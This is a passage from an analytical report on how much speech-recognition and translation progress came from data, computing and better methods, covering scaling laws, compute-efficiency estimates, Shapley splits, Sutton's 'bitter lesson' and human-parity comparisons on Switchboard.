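| Straight line through the results at 1 and 123 hours | 7,300 | 35,000 |
| Power law through the results at 33 and 123 hours | 21 million | never |

Zero errors was also too strict a target, since human transcribers make errors too. A target of 5% cuts the hours of training data needed on the first line by a factor of 11. Reaching 5% takes about 300 times as many hours on a power law as on the straight line, though both curves pass through the same two results.

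The part of Moore's forecast that assumed unchanged methods is hard to check, because researchers stopped using Gaussian mixtures before anyone trained them on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. The closest result is Google's 16.0% error rate with Gaussian mixtures trained on well over 5,870 hours, which is in the middle of Moore's range for 10,000 hours. That result is for voice input rather than broadcast news, so it supports the forecast only weakly.

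With newer methods, systems needed far less speech than Moore's extrapolations implied. On Switchboard, which is harder to recognize than broadcast news, IBM reached a record word error rate of 4.3% with about 2,000 hours of training speech, and 5.0% with 300 hours. Moore was right that the field needed better methods, and his figures are wrong only if read as a forecast of how much speech it would eventually need.

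Developers have since collected the amounts of speech that Moore thought impractical. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that the standard version of OpenAI's Whisper was trained on more than 75 years of speech (about 660,000 hours), and that the system that outperformed human listeners in the study it describes was trained on more than 500 years (about 4.4 million hours). Both figures fall within Moore's ranges for near-zero error, but this is mostly a coincidence. Whisper is a neural system, it still makes errors, and its developers were not trying to improve on one news test.

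Moore's comparison with children has held up better. By his estimate, a ten-year-old has heard less than one four-hundredth as much speech as the system trained on 500 years of audio. The system trained on less varied speech can do well on a single test with a few hundred hours of training data, but matching human accuracy across accents and noisy conditions has so far required much more speech than a person hears in a lifetime.

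### A fixed gain for each doubling in translation

In translation, the best-known early experiment varied only the amount of text used to train the language model. Saphra and colleagues describe a 2005 keynote where Franz Och showed Google's results as a bar chart of BLEU scores against the number of training words. The largest system had learned from well over a trillion words on more than a thousand processor cores. Each doubling of the text added about the same amount to the score. The listeners were shaken because adding text had brought larger gains than years of work on better models. A 2007 paper by Brants and colleagues at Google confirmed the logarithmic pattern.

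Translated text was much scarcer, and Google's statistical translation service covered only Arabic and English when it launched in 2006. Researchers spent much of the following years finding or making parallel texts for other language pairs, for example by collecting Haitian Creole translations after the 2010 earthquake.

Earlier studies had found that doubling the amount of translated text also adds a roughly fixed number of BLEU points, with both statistical and neural systems. Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021) offer a possible explanation in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained Transformers of six sizes to translate German, Russian and Chinese into English, on subsets ranging from about 0.1% of the data to all of it. The full sets had between 28 and 51 million training examples. They first measured loss rather than BLEU. Loss is low when the system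 gives a high probability to each next piece of the reference translation.

For networks large enough to make use of the data, the loss followed a power law with b between 0.35 and 0.43. BLEU, in turn, rose exponentially as the loss fell. Putting the two together gives

BLEU ≈ C · e^(−K / D^b)

where C and K are constants that depend on the language pair and the set-up. Suppose that C is 50, b is 0.4 and the first system scores 6.8. Five doublings of the data then raise the score to 11.0, 15.9, 20.9, 25.8 and 30.3. Each adds between 4 and 5 points, so the curve looks like a straight line. Five more doublings take it only to 44.1, and the last of them adds 1.7 points. The fixed gain per doubling is therefore a good description of the middle of the curve, and extending it too far would overestimate the later scores.

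The method worked well for short-range prediction. When Gordon and colleagues used only the smallest subsets, in most cases 3% to 6% of the data, their estimates of b were within 0.03 of the estimates from the full dataset. A developer could therefore have run small experiments first and used them to predict the result of training on all the data. All of these predictions were for the same kind of network on the same test.

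Predicting BLEU from loss is less reliable. The relationship became noisy for BLEU scores below 15, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghorbani et al., 2022) found a more serious problem when varying model size. Loss and BLEU improved together on sentences first written in the target language, but on sentences first written in the source language, which is what users normally want translated, BLEU eventually stopped improving while loss continued to improve. It is unclear whether the translations had stopped improving or BLEU had stopped reflecting the improvement.

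Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, confirmed that loss follows a power law in the number of training examples. Hestness and colleagues had already found a much smaller b for translation, 0.128, when they counted wrongly predicted pieces of words in German-to-English translation. The next table shows what each value of b implies:

| Experiment | What counts as error | b | Removed per doubling | Data needed to halve it |
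|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamel and colleagues, 33 to 123 hours | Wrong words | 0.106 | 7% | about 700 times |
| Hestness and colleagues, speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Droppo and Elibol | Avoidable error in predicting sound | 0.019 | 1.3% | beyond any real collection |
| Hestness and colleagues, translation | Wrong pieces of words | 0.128 | 8% | about 220 times |
| Gordon and colleagues | Loss | 0.35–0.43 | 22–26% | 5 to 7 times |

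These figures don't show whether translation or speech recognition benefits more from data, because the choice of measure alone can change b a great deal. In an image-recognition experiment by Hestness and colleagues, b was 0.309 when only the network's first guess counted and 0.488 when a correct answer among its first five guesses counted, with the same networks and images. The first two rows are a little more comparable, because both measure transcription errors. They suggest that neural recognisers may have had a steeper curve than the statistical ones Moore examined, although the speech and the scoring differed.

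### Where the neural and statistical curves cross

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared how neural and statistical systems improved with more training data. They trained both to translate English into Spanish on the same data, starting with 1/1024 of the collection and doubling the amount until they reached all 385.7 million English words. With the smallest subset, about 377,000 words, the statistical system scored 16.4 BLEU and the neural system 1.6.

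The neural system's output at that size was unrelated to the input. With two to four times as much data it got some key words right, such as "estrategia" for "strategy", and its translations became respectable at about 6 million words. It improved much faster than the statistical system as the data grew, and eventually overtook it. Which system was better therefore depended on how much of the collection the researchers used.

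In an invented example, the old method starts with half the error of the new one, but its b is 0.1, compared with 0.2 for the new method.

| Amount of data | Old method | New method | Effect of changing the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 100% more errors |
| 32 | 21% | 30% | 41% more errors |
| 1,024 | 15% | 15% | none |
| 32,768 | 10.6% | 7.5% | 29% fewer errors |

A laboratory would be right to reject the new method if it had 32 units of training data and to adopt it if it had 32,768. No single number describes how much the method improves translation in general, because the effect depends on the amount of training data. The gain in the last row comes from combining the new method with the larger training set, so it cannot be attributed to either alone.

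The crossing is compatible with the finding of Hestness and colleagues that better designs leave b unchanged if improvements within a family of systems mostly lower the curve and a change of family can also change its slope. Hestness and colleagues compared neural networks with other neural networks, whereas Koehn and Knowles compared two families. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since it comes from a few designs and one language pair, and Droppo and Elibol found a small difference in slope between two neural designs.

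Developers can also lower the crossing point by learning to train a new method on little data. Gordon and colleagues found that their networks stopped following the power law with less than about 5 megabytes of text, or roughly 40,000 sentence pairs. The cause appeared to be the vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, about half of which never occurred in such a small training set. With a vocabulary of 2,000 pieces, the networks returned to the expected curve. The smallest subsets in the experiment by Koehn and Knowles were in the same range, so part of the neural system's failure there may have come from its settings. Edinburgh's researchers lowered the crossing point in another way, by giving their network back-translated text.

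Before one method overtook another, how much each improved with more data would have been a better sign of which would win than their current scores. A method that scores worse at every data size tested but gains more from each doubling is likely to overtake its rival if the data keep growing and the difference in gains persists. Measuring those gains requires training each method on several amounts of data, which yearly competitions do not do. Predicting the outcome also requires guessing how much data there will be, and the amount of translated text varies enormously between languages.

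Gordon and colleagues studied Tagalog and Swahili, each of which had fewer than 50,000 sentence pairs with English. Assuming a price of 10 cents per translated word, they predicted that doubling either collection would cost about $60,000 and add 10 to 15 BLEU points. They warned that predictions for collections this small were noisy, and they did not buy the data to check. At the same price per word, doubling the English–Spanish collection of Koehn and Knowles would cost about $39 million and probably add much less.

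## Estimates of how much came from computing power and how much from better methods

Researchers who train on more data usually use a larger network too, so a larger training set also means more computing. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, they have to hold either the score or the amount of computing constant. A few direct comparisons of this kind exist for translation. Speech recognition has a longer run of scores on one test, but few developers published how much computing they used.

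### How much less computing the Transformer needed

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used fixed-performance comparisons, which count the arithmetic operations a newer system needs in training to reach an older system's score. If it needs half as many as the older system did, the method has become twice as efficient by this measure. Faster chips do not change the result, because an operation counts the same on any machine.

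The two translation comparisons both used the English-to-French test of WMT 2014, with the 2017 Transformer as the newer system. One compared it with seq2seq, an encoder-decoder network from 2014, and the other with the neural system that Google introduced in 2016.

Training seq2seq took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations. The smaller version of the Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ for its whole run, which is 12 times less. But the Transformer didn't need the whole run to match seq2seq. Its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it had reached the older system's score about 20% of the way through. Counting only that part of the run gives

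4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) = 61

Google's 2016 system took 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations and the larger version of the Transformer 2.3 × 10¹⁹. Dividing one by the other gives only about 6, although the published figure is 9. The missing step is again the unfinished run. The larger Transformer matched Google's score after 68% of its training, and 6.1 divided by 0.68 is 9. (The paper's appendix describes the 68% as the smaller model's progress towards the seq2seq score, which appears to be a copying slip, since the calculation uses the larger model's total.) OpenAI, where both researchers worked, also published the target scores:

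| | Seq2seq, 2014 | Google's system, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Score to match (BLEU) | 34.8 | 39.92 |
| Operations to train the older system | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations in the Transformer's full run | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Ratio of the full runs | 12 | 6 |
| Part of the run needed to match the score | 20% | 68% |
| Reduction in training compute | 61 times | 9 times |

A 61-fold reduction in three years means efficiency doubled about every six months, and a 9-fold reduction in one year means a doubling every four months. In image recognition, where Hernandez and Brown had results for 16 networks, the doubling time was 16 months.

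The larger Transformer's full run used a little over half as much computing as seq2seq, yet it scored 41.0 where seq2seq had scored 34.8. More training compute therefore cannot explain this gain of about 6 points. Better use of data might explain some of it, since the two systems were scored on the same test but did not necessarily learn from the same sentences.

### What the two figures depend on

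The 61-fold figure depends most on the approximate estimate that the Transformer matched seq2seq after 20% of its training run, which multiplies the raw ratio by five. If it had matched seq2seq after 15% of the run, the figure would be 81, and after 25% it would be 48. Scores in the middle of a run also depend on the training schedule, which sets how much the network adjusts at each step. In their image experiments, Hernandez and Brown found that smoothing this schedule often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

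The count for the older systems, by contrast, covers their whole training runs, including any part that hardly improved the score. This inflated the same paper's best-known result, a 44-fold reduction in the computing needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made neural networks popular in 2012. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. Stopping there would have made the reduction 30-fold. If the same share of the seq2seq run was unproductive, the 61-fold reduction falls to 42-fold.

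OpenAI lists seq2seq as an ensemble, meaning that several separately trained networks produced the translation together. This was another inefficiency, because ensembles use much more compute for a small gain in accuracy. Edinburgh's four networks together scored only 0.8 BLEU points higher than one. A single seq2seq network would have used much less compute, but it would also have given the Transformer a lower score to match, so it is unclear what the ratio would have been.

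The target scores come from different papers, whose authors may have split text into words differently. Such choices can move a BLEU score by up to 1.8 points. The Transformer needed about 24 times as much computing to get from 34.8 to 39.92 BLEU, or roughly one doubling for each 1.1 points. An error of 1.8 points in the target would therefore change the measured saving by a factor of about three. This estimate is rough because the two Transformer scores come from models of different sizes.

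A more basic problem is that both comparisons end with the Transformer, one of the most successful designs in the history of the field. They are therefore not independent measurements of the rate of progress, and a series that begins just before a major change and ends just after it will show fast progress. Among Transformers that used no back-translation, the English-to-German score rose by only 1.7 points in the next three years. OpenAI invited other researchers to submit more efficient systems for the same two scores, but its published table lists no translation system later than the Transformer. Two pairs of systems are weak evidence that a six-month doubling time could last a decade, which would cut the computing power needed for training a million-fold.

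A target can also be too easy or too hard. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that Hernandez and Brown's estimate for image recognition could vary about tenfold depending on the accuracy chosen as the target. Newer methods save little when an early system can reach the target with a little more computing, but an early system might never reach a hard target, and then the saving has no limit. The translation figures use as targets whatever scores the older systems happened to get.

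The comparison covers only English to French, a language pair with a lot of translated text. In the experiments that varied the amount of data, neural systems did far worse than statistical ones when translated text was scarce. Those results don't apply directly to a comparison of seq2seq with the Transformer, since both are neural, but they are a reason not to assume that the Transformer's 61-fold saving in computing holds for every language.

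Some of the omissions make the gain look too small. Nobody had tuned the Transformer to reach 34.8 BLEU with as little computing as possible. Counting operations also ignores how well the Transformer runs on parallel chips, which was one of its main practical advantages. Hernandez and Brown think their approach misses the largest improvements, because it can measure gains only after some system has reached a given score. Neither figure includes the change from statistical to neural translation. Measuring that change this way would require knowing how much computing a phrase-based system needs to score 39.92, and such a system might not reach that score with any amount of computing.

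The figures cover only the final training run, not the failed runs and searches for good settings that came before it. They therefore understate the computing power saved by a method that is easy to train, and overstate the savings from one that its developers found through a long automated search.

### How scores and computing rose together

Another way to estimate the effect of computing is to collect many published systems and see how closely their scores follow the amount each one used. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, did this with 1,058 papers on several tasks, including translation. They fitted the line

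log(1/error) = α + β · log(compute)

where β is the slope. If β is 0.1, compute has to grow with the tenth power of 1/error, and halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 times as much computing. The tenth power, 1/β, is the exponent they report.

They also calculated that, in theory, the exponent should be at least 4. The computing needed to train a network is proportional to its number of adjustable weights times the amount of data, so if the weights must grow in step with the data, the computing grows with the square of the data. In statistical theory, the error usually falls no faster than one over the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes at least four times the data and therefore at least 16 times the computing.

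For English-to-French translation, the estimated exponent was about 50. Taken literally, this means that cutting the error by a tenth takes about 200 times as much computing, and halving it takes about a million billion times as much. For English-to-German translation, there was no clear relationship between computing and error, because the systems had all used similar amounts of computing.

The estimate for French is based on 13 systems. Most papers did not report the number of operations, so Thompson and colleagues multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time. This gives the number of operations the hardware could have performed rather than the number it did. Random errors in this measure flatten the fitted line, which raises the estimated exponent.

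The systems also differ in method. Google's 2016 system used six times as much computing as the larger Transformer and scored about a point lower. A line through these two systems would suggest that more computing makes translation worse. Mixing old and new methods in one regression can therefore hide how much a given system would gain from more computing. It can also exaggerate that gain when later systems have both better methods and more computing, because all of the improvement is then attributed to computing.

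Their definition of error is also a problem. They measured it as the distance from a perfect BLEU score, so the best system at the time, with 45.6 BLEU, had an error of 54.4%. An error of 10% therefore means scoring 90 BLEU, far above what good human translators get against a single reference. Their forecast of what this would cost, around 10³⁵ dollars, reflects the limits of BLEU more than the difficulty of translation. For an error of 30%, a power law gave 10²³ billion operations and an exponential curve gave 10³⁰ billion, although the two curves fitted the existing results about equally well.

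The 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* covers 1,527 papers and withdraws the estimate for translation. Translation scores were still correlated with computing power, but the amount of computing power varied too little for a reliable estimate of the slope. Missing data were an even bigger problem for speech recognition. Thompson and colleagues collected 18 systems from 90 papers on Switchboard, only seven of which had enough information about hardware. They left speech out of the analysis, as they had in 2020.

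For image recognition, they had better records, including the number of operations for 80 networks, and found an exponent of about 12. The exponent rose to between 15 and 16 when they added the year of publication as a stand-in for better methods, so the simpler regression had overstated the effect of computing by including part of the effect of newer methods. Three years of better methods improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in computing. This is slower than the 61-fold gain in translation over the same length of time, but it is an average over many networks, while the translation figure compares only two systems.

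Hernandez and Brown combined computing and method in one estimate, though for AI in general. The computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the efficiency of image recognition grew 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in what they call effective compute. Measured in doublings, about a fifth of the increase came from method. They describe the estimate as speculative, and it mixes image recognition with quite different tasks. The best English-to-French translation system of 2017 used less computing than the best of 2016, so the general trend is a poor guide to translation in that period.

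### Grace's survey of 2013

Grace had compared the contributions of hardware and software some years earlier, just before neural translation appeared. In several fields outside language, such as chess and physics simulation, she found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the combined gain.

That estimate does not cover speech recognition or translation. Separating the two contributions requires knowing how much performance improves with computing power alone. In chess, for example, researchers have measured how many rating points a program gains when the computer's speed doubles, and can subtract that gain from the total improvement. Grace had no such measurement for word error rates or BLEU. She reprinted NIST's chart of speech recognition results and a chart comparing the translation systems that entered in both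 2008 and 2009, most of which had improved. She concluded from these and similar records that machine learning had made "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy".

She also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that in language tasks a simple program usually gets surprisingly far, moderate effort then brings a clear improvement, and after that even huge amounts of data help little. He recalled interviewing a machine translation researcher whose system had scored 0.37 BLEU, compared with 0.35 for the competition. A colleague told him that two points were very hard to gain.

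This was a fair description of the last years of the statistical method, but it did not hold for language tasks in general. Switchboard error rates were already falling again when Grace wrote. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, a later summary of her findings, warns that nobody had updated them and that progress in machine learning had since sped up.

Grace pointed out that progress that slows by one measure always speeds up by some other, and that one more percentage point of accuracy is probably worth more to a user at 90% than at 30%. On Switchboard, the error rate fell more slowly after 2011 than in the late 1990s in percentage points, but about equally fast in relative terms. Diminishing returns in percentage accuracy therefore do not show that researchers were running out of ideas.

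She suggested running historical programs on modern hardware as a better experiment. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a study of linear programming, a common type of planning problem, in which researchers ran new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Hardware had become about 20 times faster, and the programs about 9 times faster. For systems that learn from data, the equivalent is to train both old and new methods with small and large amounts of data or computing power.

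### Dividing the credit with Shapley shares

In the invented speech example near the start of this report, the error rate fell by 12 points. The larger training set lowered the error rate by 4 points if it was added first and by 13 if it was added second.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, settles the matter by averaging over all the possible orders. With two factors there are two orders, so the share for data is

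½ × (gain from data with the old method + gain from data with the new method)

and the share for method follows in the same way. In the invented example, data gets (4 + 13)/2, or 8.5 points, and method gets (8 − 1)/2, or 3.5. The two shares always add up to the total, and the order no longer matters.

Erdil and Besiroglu used these shares for image recognition. They had three factors (method, computing and data), which can be added in six different orders. Nobody had trained every old design with every new amount of data and computing, so they fitted a formula to 124 published networks and used it to predict the missing results, with the year as a proxy for the quality of the method. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, 65% of the gain came from method and 35% from computing. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a much larger network, method and computing each contributed 44% and data the other 12%. They concluded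 that, overall, method and computing mattered about equally.

For translation, the experiment by Koehn and Knowles provides all four scores directly:

| | 377,000 words | 385.7 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical system | 16.4 | 28.4 |
| Neural system | 1.6 | 31.1 |

The total gain, from the statistical system with little text to the neural system with a lot, is 14.7 BLEU points. It divides as follows:

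| Order | Credit to data | Credit to method |
|---|---|---|
| Data first, then method | +12.0 | +2.7 |
| Method first, then data | +29.5 | −14.8 |
| Shapley share | +20.75 | −6.05 |

The method accounts for −41% of the gain and data for 141%, even though the neural system had the best score of all. The arithmetic is correct, but half of the average comes from an order that no sensible laboratory would have followed, in which switching to neural translation with only 377,000 words of text lowers the score by 14.8 points.

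The split between data and method depends heavily on where the calculation starts, even for the same two kinds of system on the same test. With one sixteenth of the text, the statistical system scored 24.7 and the neural one 25.7. From there to the full collection, more data accounts for 71% of the gain and the change in method for 29%.

The scores can also be split into three parts. Data alone adds 12.0 points, method alone subtracts 14.8, and combining them adds another 17.5. The Shapley calculation gives half of this last part to each factor, though nothing about translation justifies an equal split. Reporting the three parts separately is more informative because it shows that the biggest gain depended on both data and method.

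For speech recognition, IBM's results on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test make a similar calculation possible:

| | About 300 hours of speech | About 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2014 and 2015 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| IBM, 2021 | 5.0% | 4.3% |

The error rate fell by 6.1 percentage points in total. Averaging the two estimates for each part attributes (2.4 + 0.7)/2, or about 1.6 points, to transcribed speech and (3.7 + 5.4)/2, or about 4.6 points, to everything else. These are a quarter and three quarters of the drop. Using relative errors instead of percentage points changes the split only slightly, to 23% and 77%.

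Unlike the translation experiment, this comparison is not controlled. IBM's 8.0% system came a year after its 10.4% system and also had a better design, so the share credited to data is probably too high. "Everything else" includes better networks, better language models and more computing, which can't be separated without published compute figures. The split also depends on how much each factor changed. IBM's larger training set had about seven times as much speech as the smaller one, while Koehn and Knowles increased their text about a thousandfold, so the two calculations don't show that data matters more in translation than in speech recognition.

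### The dispute over the bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and error), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computing power have always beaten methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. Speech recognition is one of his main examples. In his account, many of the systems entered in DARPA's 1970s programme relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, and they lost to statistical methods that did more computation. Deep learning then used even less human knowledge and even more computing. He thought researchers find this bitter because building in what they know is satisfying and helps at first, but later holds progress back.

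Harpy, the system that met DARPA's goal in the 1970s, only partly supports Sutton's claim about computation. It relied on search, one of the two general methods he recommends (the other is learning), but it also depended on a narrow, hand-written grammar. The longer trend from hand-written rules to statistics and then to neural networks fits his account better.

One objection is that more computing was often useless until somebody found a better method. On Switchboard, making a network wider helped far less than making it deeper, and the Transformer outscored seq2seq with less computing. Sutton can accept both results because his essay does not claim that computing is enough without a method that can use it well. Deep networks and Transformers are general methods of this kind. The 61-fold figure is therefore evidence against the view that progress came mostly from bigger machines, but it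 is consistent with Sutton's view of which methods succeed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a stronger objection in a reply called *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human knowledge had moved into the design of the networks. Convolutional networks, for example, work well on images because people built in the assumption that an object remains the same when it moves within the picture. IBM's record speech recogniser of 2015 included such a network. The deep networks of 2011 likewise took their list of context-dependent speech sounds from the older systems. It is hard to say whether this refutes Sutton, because he gives no clear rule for when an assumption is general enough to be allowed. Later systems did drop some of these inherited parts, as Sutton would expect.

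The need for data is another difficulty for Sutton's argument. The statistical and neural systems learned from speech that people had transcribed and sentences that people had translated. These transcripts and translations are also human knowledge, though not written as rules, and cheaper chips do not produce more of them. Where they are scarce, rule-based systems can survive, as the one for Northern Sámi at WMT in 2026 shows. Sutton could answer that this is only a matter of time, but a claim about the long run with no date is of little use to someone choosing a method now. Speech researchers who bet on neural networks in 1990 had to wait about twenty years.

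Much of the disagreement would remain even with complete records of computing use, because methods and computing each made the other more productive. Faster machines let researchers try more ideas, and Thompson and colleagues suggest that better algorithms may themselves require more computing to find. Conversely, OpenAI notes that a more efficient method lets researchers run more experiments for the same money. A Shapley share would divide this joint effect equally between methods and computing, a split that both Sutton and his critics would have reason to dispute.

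Sutton attributes the pattern mainly to the steadily falling price of computing. According to Thompson and colleagues, the largest training runs grew about tenfold every year from 2012 to 2019, while the whole move to graphics processors had brought only about a 35-fold gain. Most of the growth came from running more machines for longer, which costs more. In those years, the supply of computing depended at least as much on what companies were willing to spend as on the price of each operation.

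## Comparisons with human professionals and measurements of their work

Researchers mostly use word error rates and BLEU scores to compare machines with earlier machines. Some have also given people the same recordings and texts to find out whether a better score means that a system can do a transcriber's or translator's work. Others have timed professionals working with machine help. Such comparisons are difficult because people's results vary with their training, their instructions and the time they have.

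### How far behind recognisers were in 1997

Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, collected the lowest published error rates of people and machines on six sets of recordings. These are some of them:

| Material | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 0.009% | 0.72% |
| Naval queries (Resource Management) | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Newspaper sentences with loud car noise | about 1% | 12.8% |
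| Business news, good close microphone | about 0.4% | 6.6% |
| Business news, cheap microphone | 0.8% | about 24% |
| Switchboard conversations | 4% | 43% |

The first row counts strings with at least one error, and the other rows count incorrect words. The gap in percentage points was largest on Switchboard, where the machine made 11 times as many errors as people did. The ratio was largest on digits, where the machine made 80 times as many.

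Recognisers were much worse than people at telling sounds apart, as well as at guessing words from context. Lippmann compared listeners who heard grammatical nonsense, built from a list of 1,000 words, with a recogniser that treated all of its 1,000 words as equally likely at every point. The listeners got 2% of the words wrong and the recogniser 17%. Speaking style also affected recognisers' accuracy. In an experiment Lippmann cites, people held telephone conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. A recogniser's error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the same words read aloud.

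These human error rates come from favourable conditions. Listeners could often replay the recordings, and experimenters corrected the spelling of names. The business news figures come from majority votes among three listeners, which had an error rate of 0.5% averaged over all microphones, compared with 1.9% for individuals. The machine rates are also favourable, because Lippmann chose the best recogniser for each kind of material. Human error rates also depend on the listener. On one set of newspaper sentences, native speakers of English had an error rate of 2.6%, Dutch listeners 7.4% and three good recognisers 12.6%.

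### Microsoft's parity claim and IBM's reply

Researchers quoted a 4% human error rate for Switchboard for twenty years, although *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* traces the figure to a "personal communication". Microsoft's team therefore measured a new human rate on the 2000 test. The team added the recordings to a commercial transcription company's ordinary work one week in 2016, without telling the transcribers it was an experiment. One person transcribed each segment, and a second listened again and corrected the transcript. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* describes how IBM then had Appen, another transcription company, repeat the measurement more carefully.

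| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription company, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's system, 2021 | 4.3% | 6.8% |

On the Switchboard part of the test, Microsoft's system made about 20 fewer errors than the professional transcribers in 21,400 words. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) confirms that the differences on both parts of the test are not statistically significant. The evidence supported the claim that the system equalled the transcription company's routine work, which is narrower than "human parity" suggests.

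IBM's procedure differed from Microsoft's. Appen knew about the experiment, chose three transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. A fourth person checked their transcripts, and IBM reported the one that scored best on the test. According to Stolcke and Droppo, IBM's transcribers could also hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's heard short segments in isolation, which is also how the recogniser processed them. This probably explains much of the difference on CallHome, where friends and relatives mention people and events that a stranger cannot identify from one sentence.

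Both human error rates are legitimate. Microsoft's 5.9% describes what a customer normally gets, and IBM's 5.1% is closer to what skilled people can achieve. The difference would have been trivial when machines had a 43% error rate, but in 2016 it determined whether a machine had caught up. Even IBM's figure was not the lowest people could reach, since more transcribers could have compared notes. In an earlier study of similar telephone calls, very careful transcribers still disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of the words, and quick ones on 9.6%.

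In 2017, IBM called human parity on CallHome "a distant dream". Four years later, its system matched the best transcriber's 6.8% error rate there, and by then it had also beaten the best transcriber's 5.1% on Switchboard. Microsoft's researchers softened their wording in the journal version of their paper, published in September 2017. *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues) compares the system with "commercial bulk transcription" and limits the conclusion to cases with enough matching training data.

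People and machines with equal error rates could still make different kinds of error. In response to Language Log's post on the announcement, *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), one reader objected that human mistakes usually preserve the gist while machine mistakes are often bizarre. Stolcke and Droppo tested something close to this at a conference in 2017 by showing visitors pairs of faulty transcripts of the same utterance, one by a person and one by the machine, alongside the correct version. Visitors identified the human transcript in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not reliably better than guessing. The test was informal, but most of the visitors knew something about speech technology.

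The recogniser's one distinctive weakness was that it often wrote "uh-huh", which encourages the other person to go on, where the speaker had said "uh", which signals that the speaker has more to say. Human transcribers rarely confused the two, because they serve opposite purposes, but they left out more words than the recogniser did, most often "I".

### Faults in the Switchboard test

IBM's researchers suspected that the Switchboard part of the test favoured machines, because 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the usual training recordings. Stolcke and Droppo compared error rates on those speakers with error rates on the other four. Microsoft's system averaged 5.9% on the familiar speakers and 7.5% on the new ones. Human transcribers, who had not been trained on any of the speakers, showed a similar gap, averaging 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four new speakers were apparently just harder to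 understand. With only four of them, though, the comparison could easily miss an advantage of a percentage point or so from familiar voices.

The reference transcripts were a larger problem. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, a linguist checked them against the recordings with the help of four independent human transcripts. Some errors were ordinary mishearings, but most of the changes undid the work of a faulty program. It had expanded every contraction, so that the reference contained "I am" even where the speaker had said "I'm". The researchers then rescored the output of IBM's record system of 2021:

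| Scoring | IBM's word error rate |
|---|---|
| Original references, later official word rules | 4.39% |
| Corrected references | 2.72% |
| Contractions counted once, not as two words | 2.63% |
| "Uh", "uh-huh" and similar sounds left out | 2.37% |
| Each conversation scored as one long segment | 2.30% |

Correcting the references removed 38% of the measured errors. The remaining steps changed the scoring rules, so 2.3% should not be counted as an improvement on 4.3%. But faulty references probably exaggerated the slowdown after 2017. If they and the scoring rules together added about 2 percentage points to the error rate in both 2017 and 2021, the rate without them fell by 7% a year, rather than the measured 4%. This is only a rough estimate because nobody has rescored the 2017 system.

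The researchers also bought transcripts from human transcription services and scored them the same way. The best two had error rates of 4.33% and 4.84%, roughly twice the rate of IBM's system. The comparison was not quite equal, because IBM's system worked on segments people had already marked out, and its training data included most of the speakers. Any effect from the linguist's use of human transcripts would have favoured the human services.

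Microsoft's commercial recogniser, working on whole recordings without marked segments, had an error rate of 4.50% and cost 3.3 cents a minute. The human service with an error rate of 4.33% charged $2.75 a minute, about 80 times as much. People still did slightly better than the commercial recognisers on precision, the share of words in a transcript that are correct. The two best human services scored about 97.5%, and Microsoft's recogniser scored 96.4% on whole recordings. The human transcribers' errors were mainly omitted words, often stutters and repetitions that a reader would not miss.

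### Accents, noise and ordinary conversation

The human comparisons on Switchboard involve American speakers on the telephone. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, tested twelve freely available recognisers on 129 hours of new recordings, in which people with fourteen accents acted out calls between customers and service staff. Since the recordings had never been public, the systems could not have trained on them. These are the results for the most accurate recogniser, a model from Alibaba, and the average of all twelve:

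| Accent | Best recogniser | Average of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| General American | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| African American | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| British | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Indian | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| Singaporean | 10.9% | 14.8% |
| Scottish | 11.1% | 14.1% |

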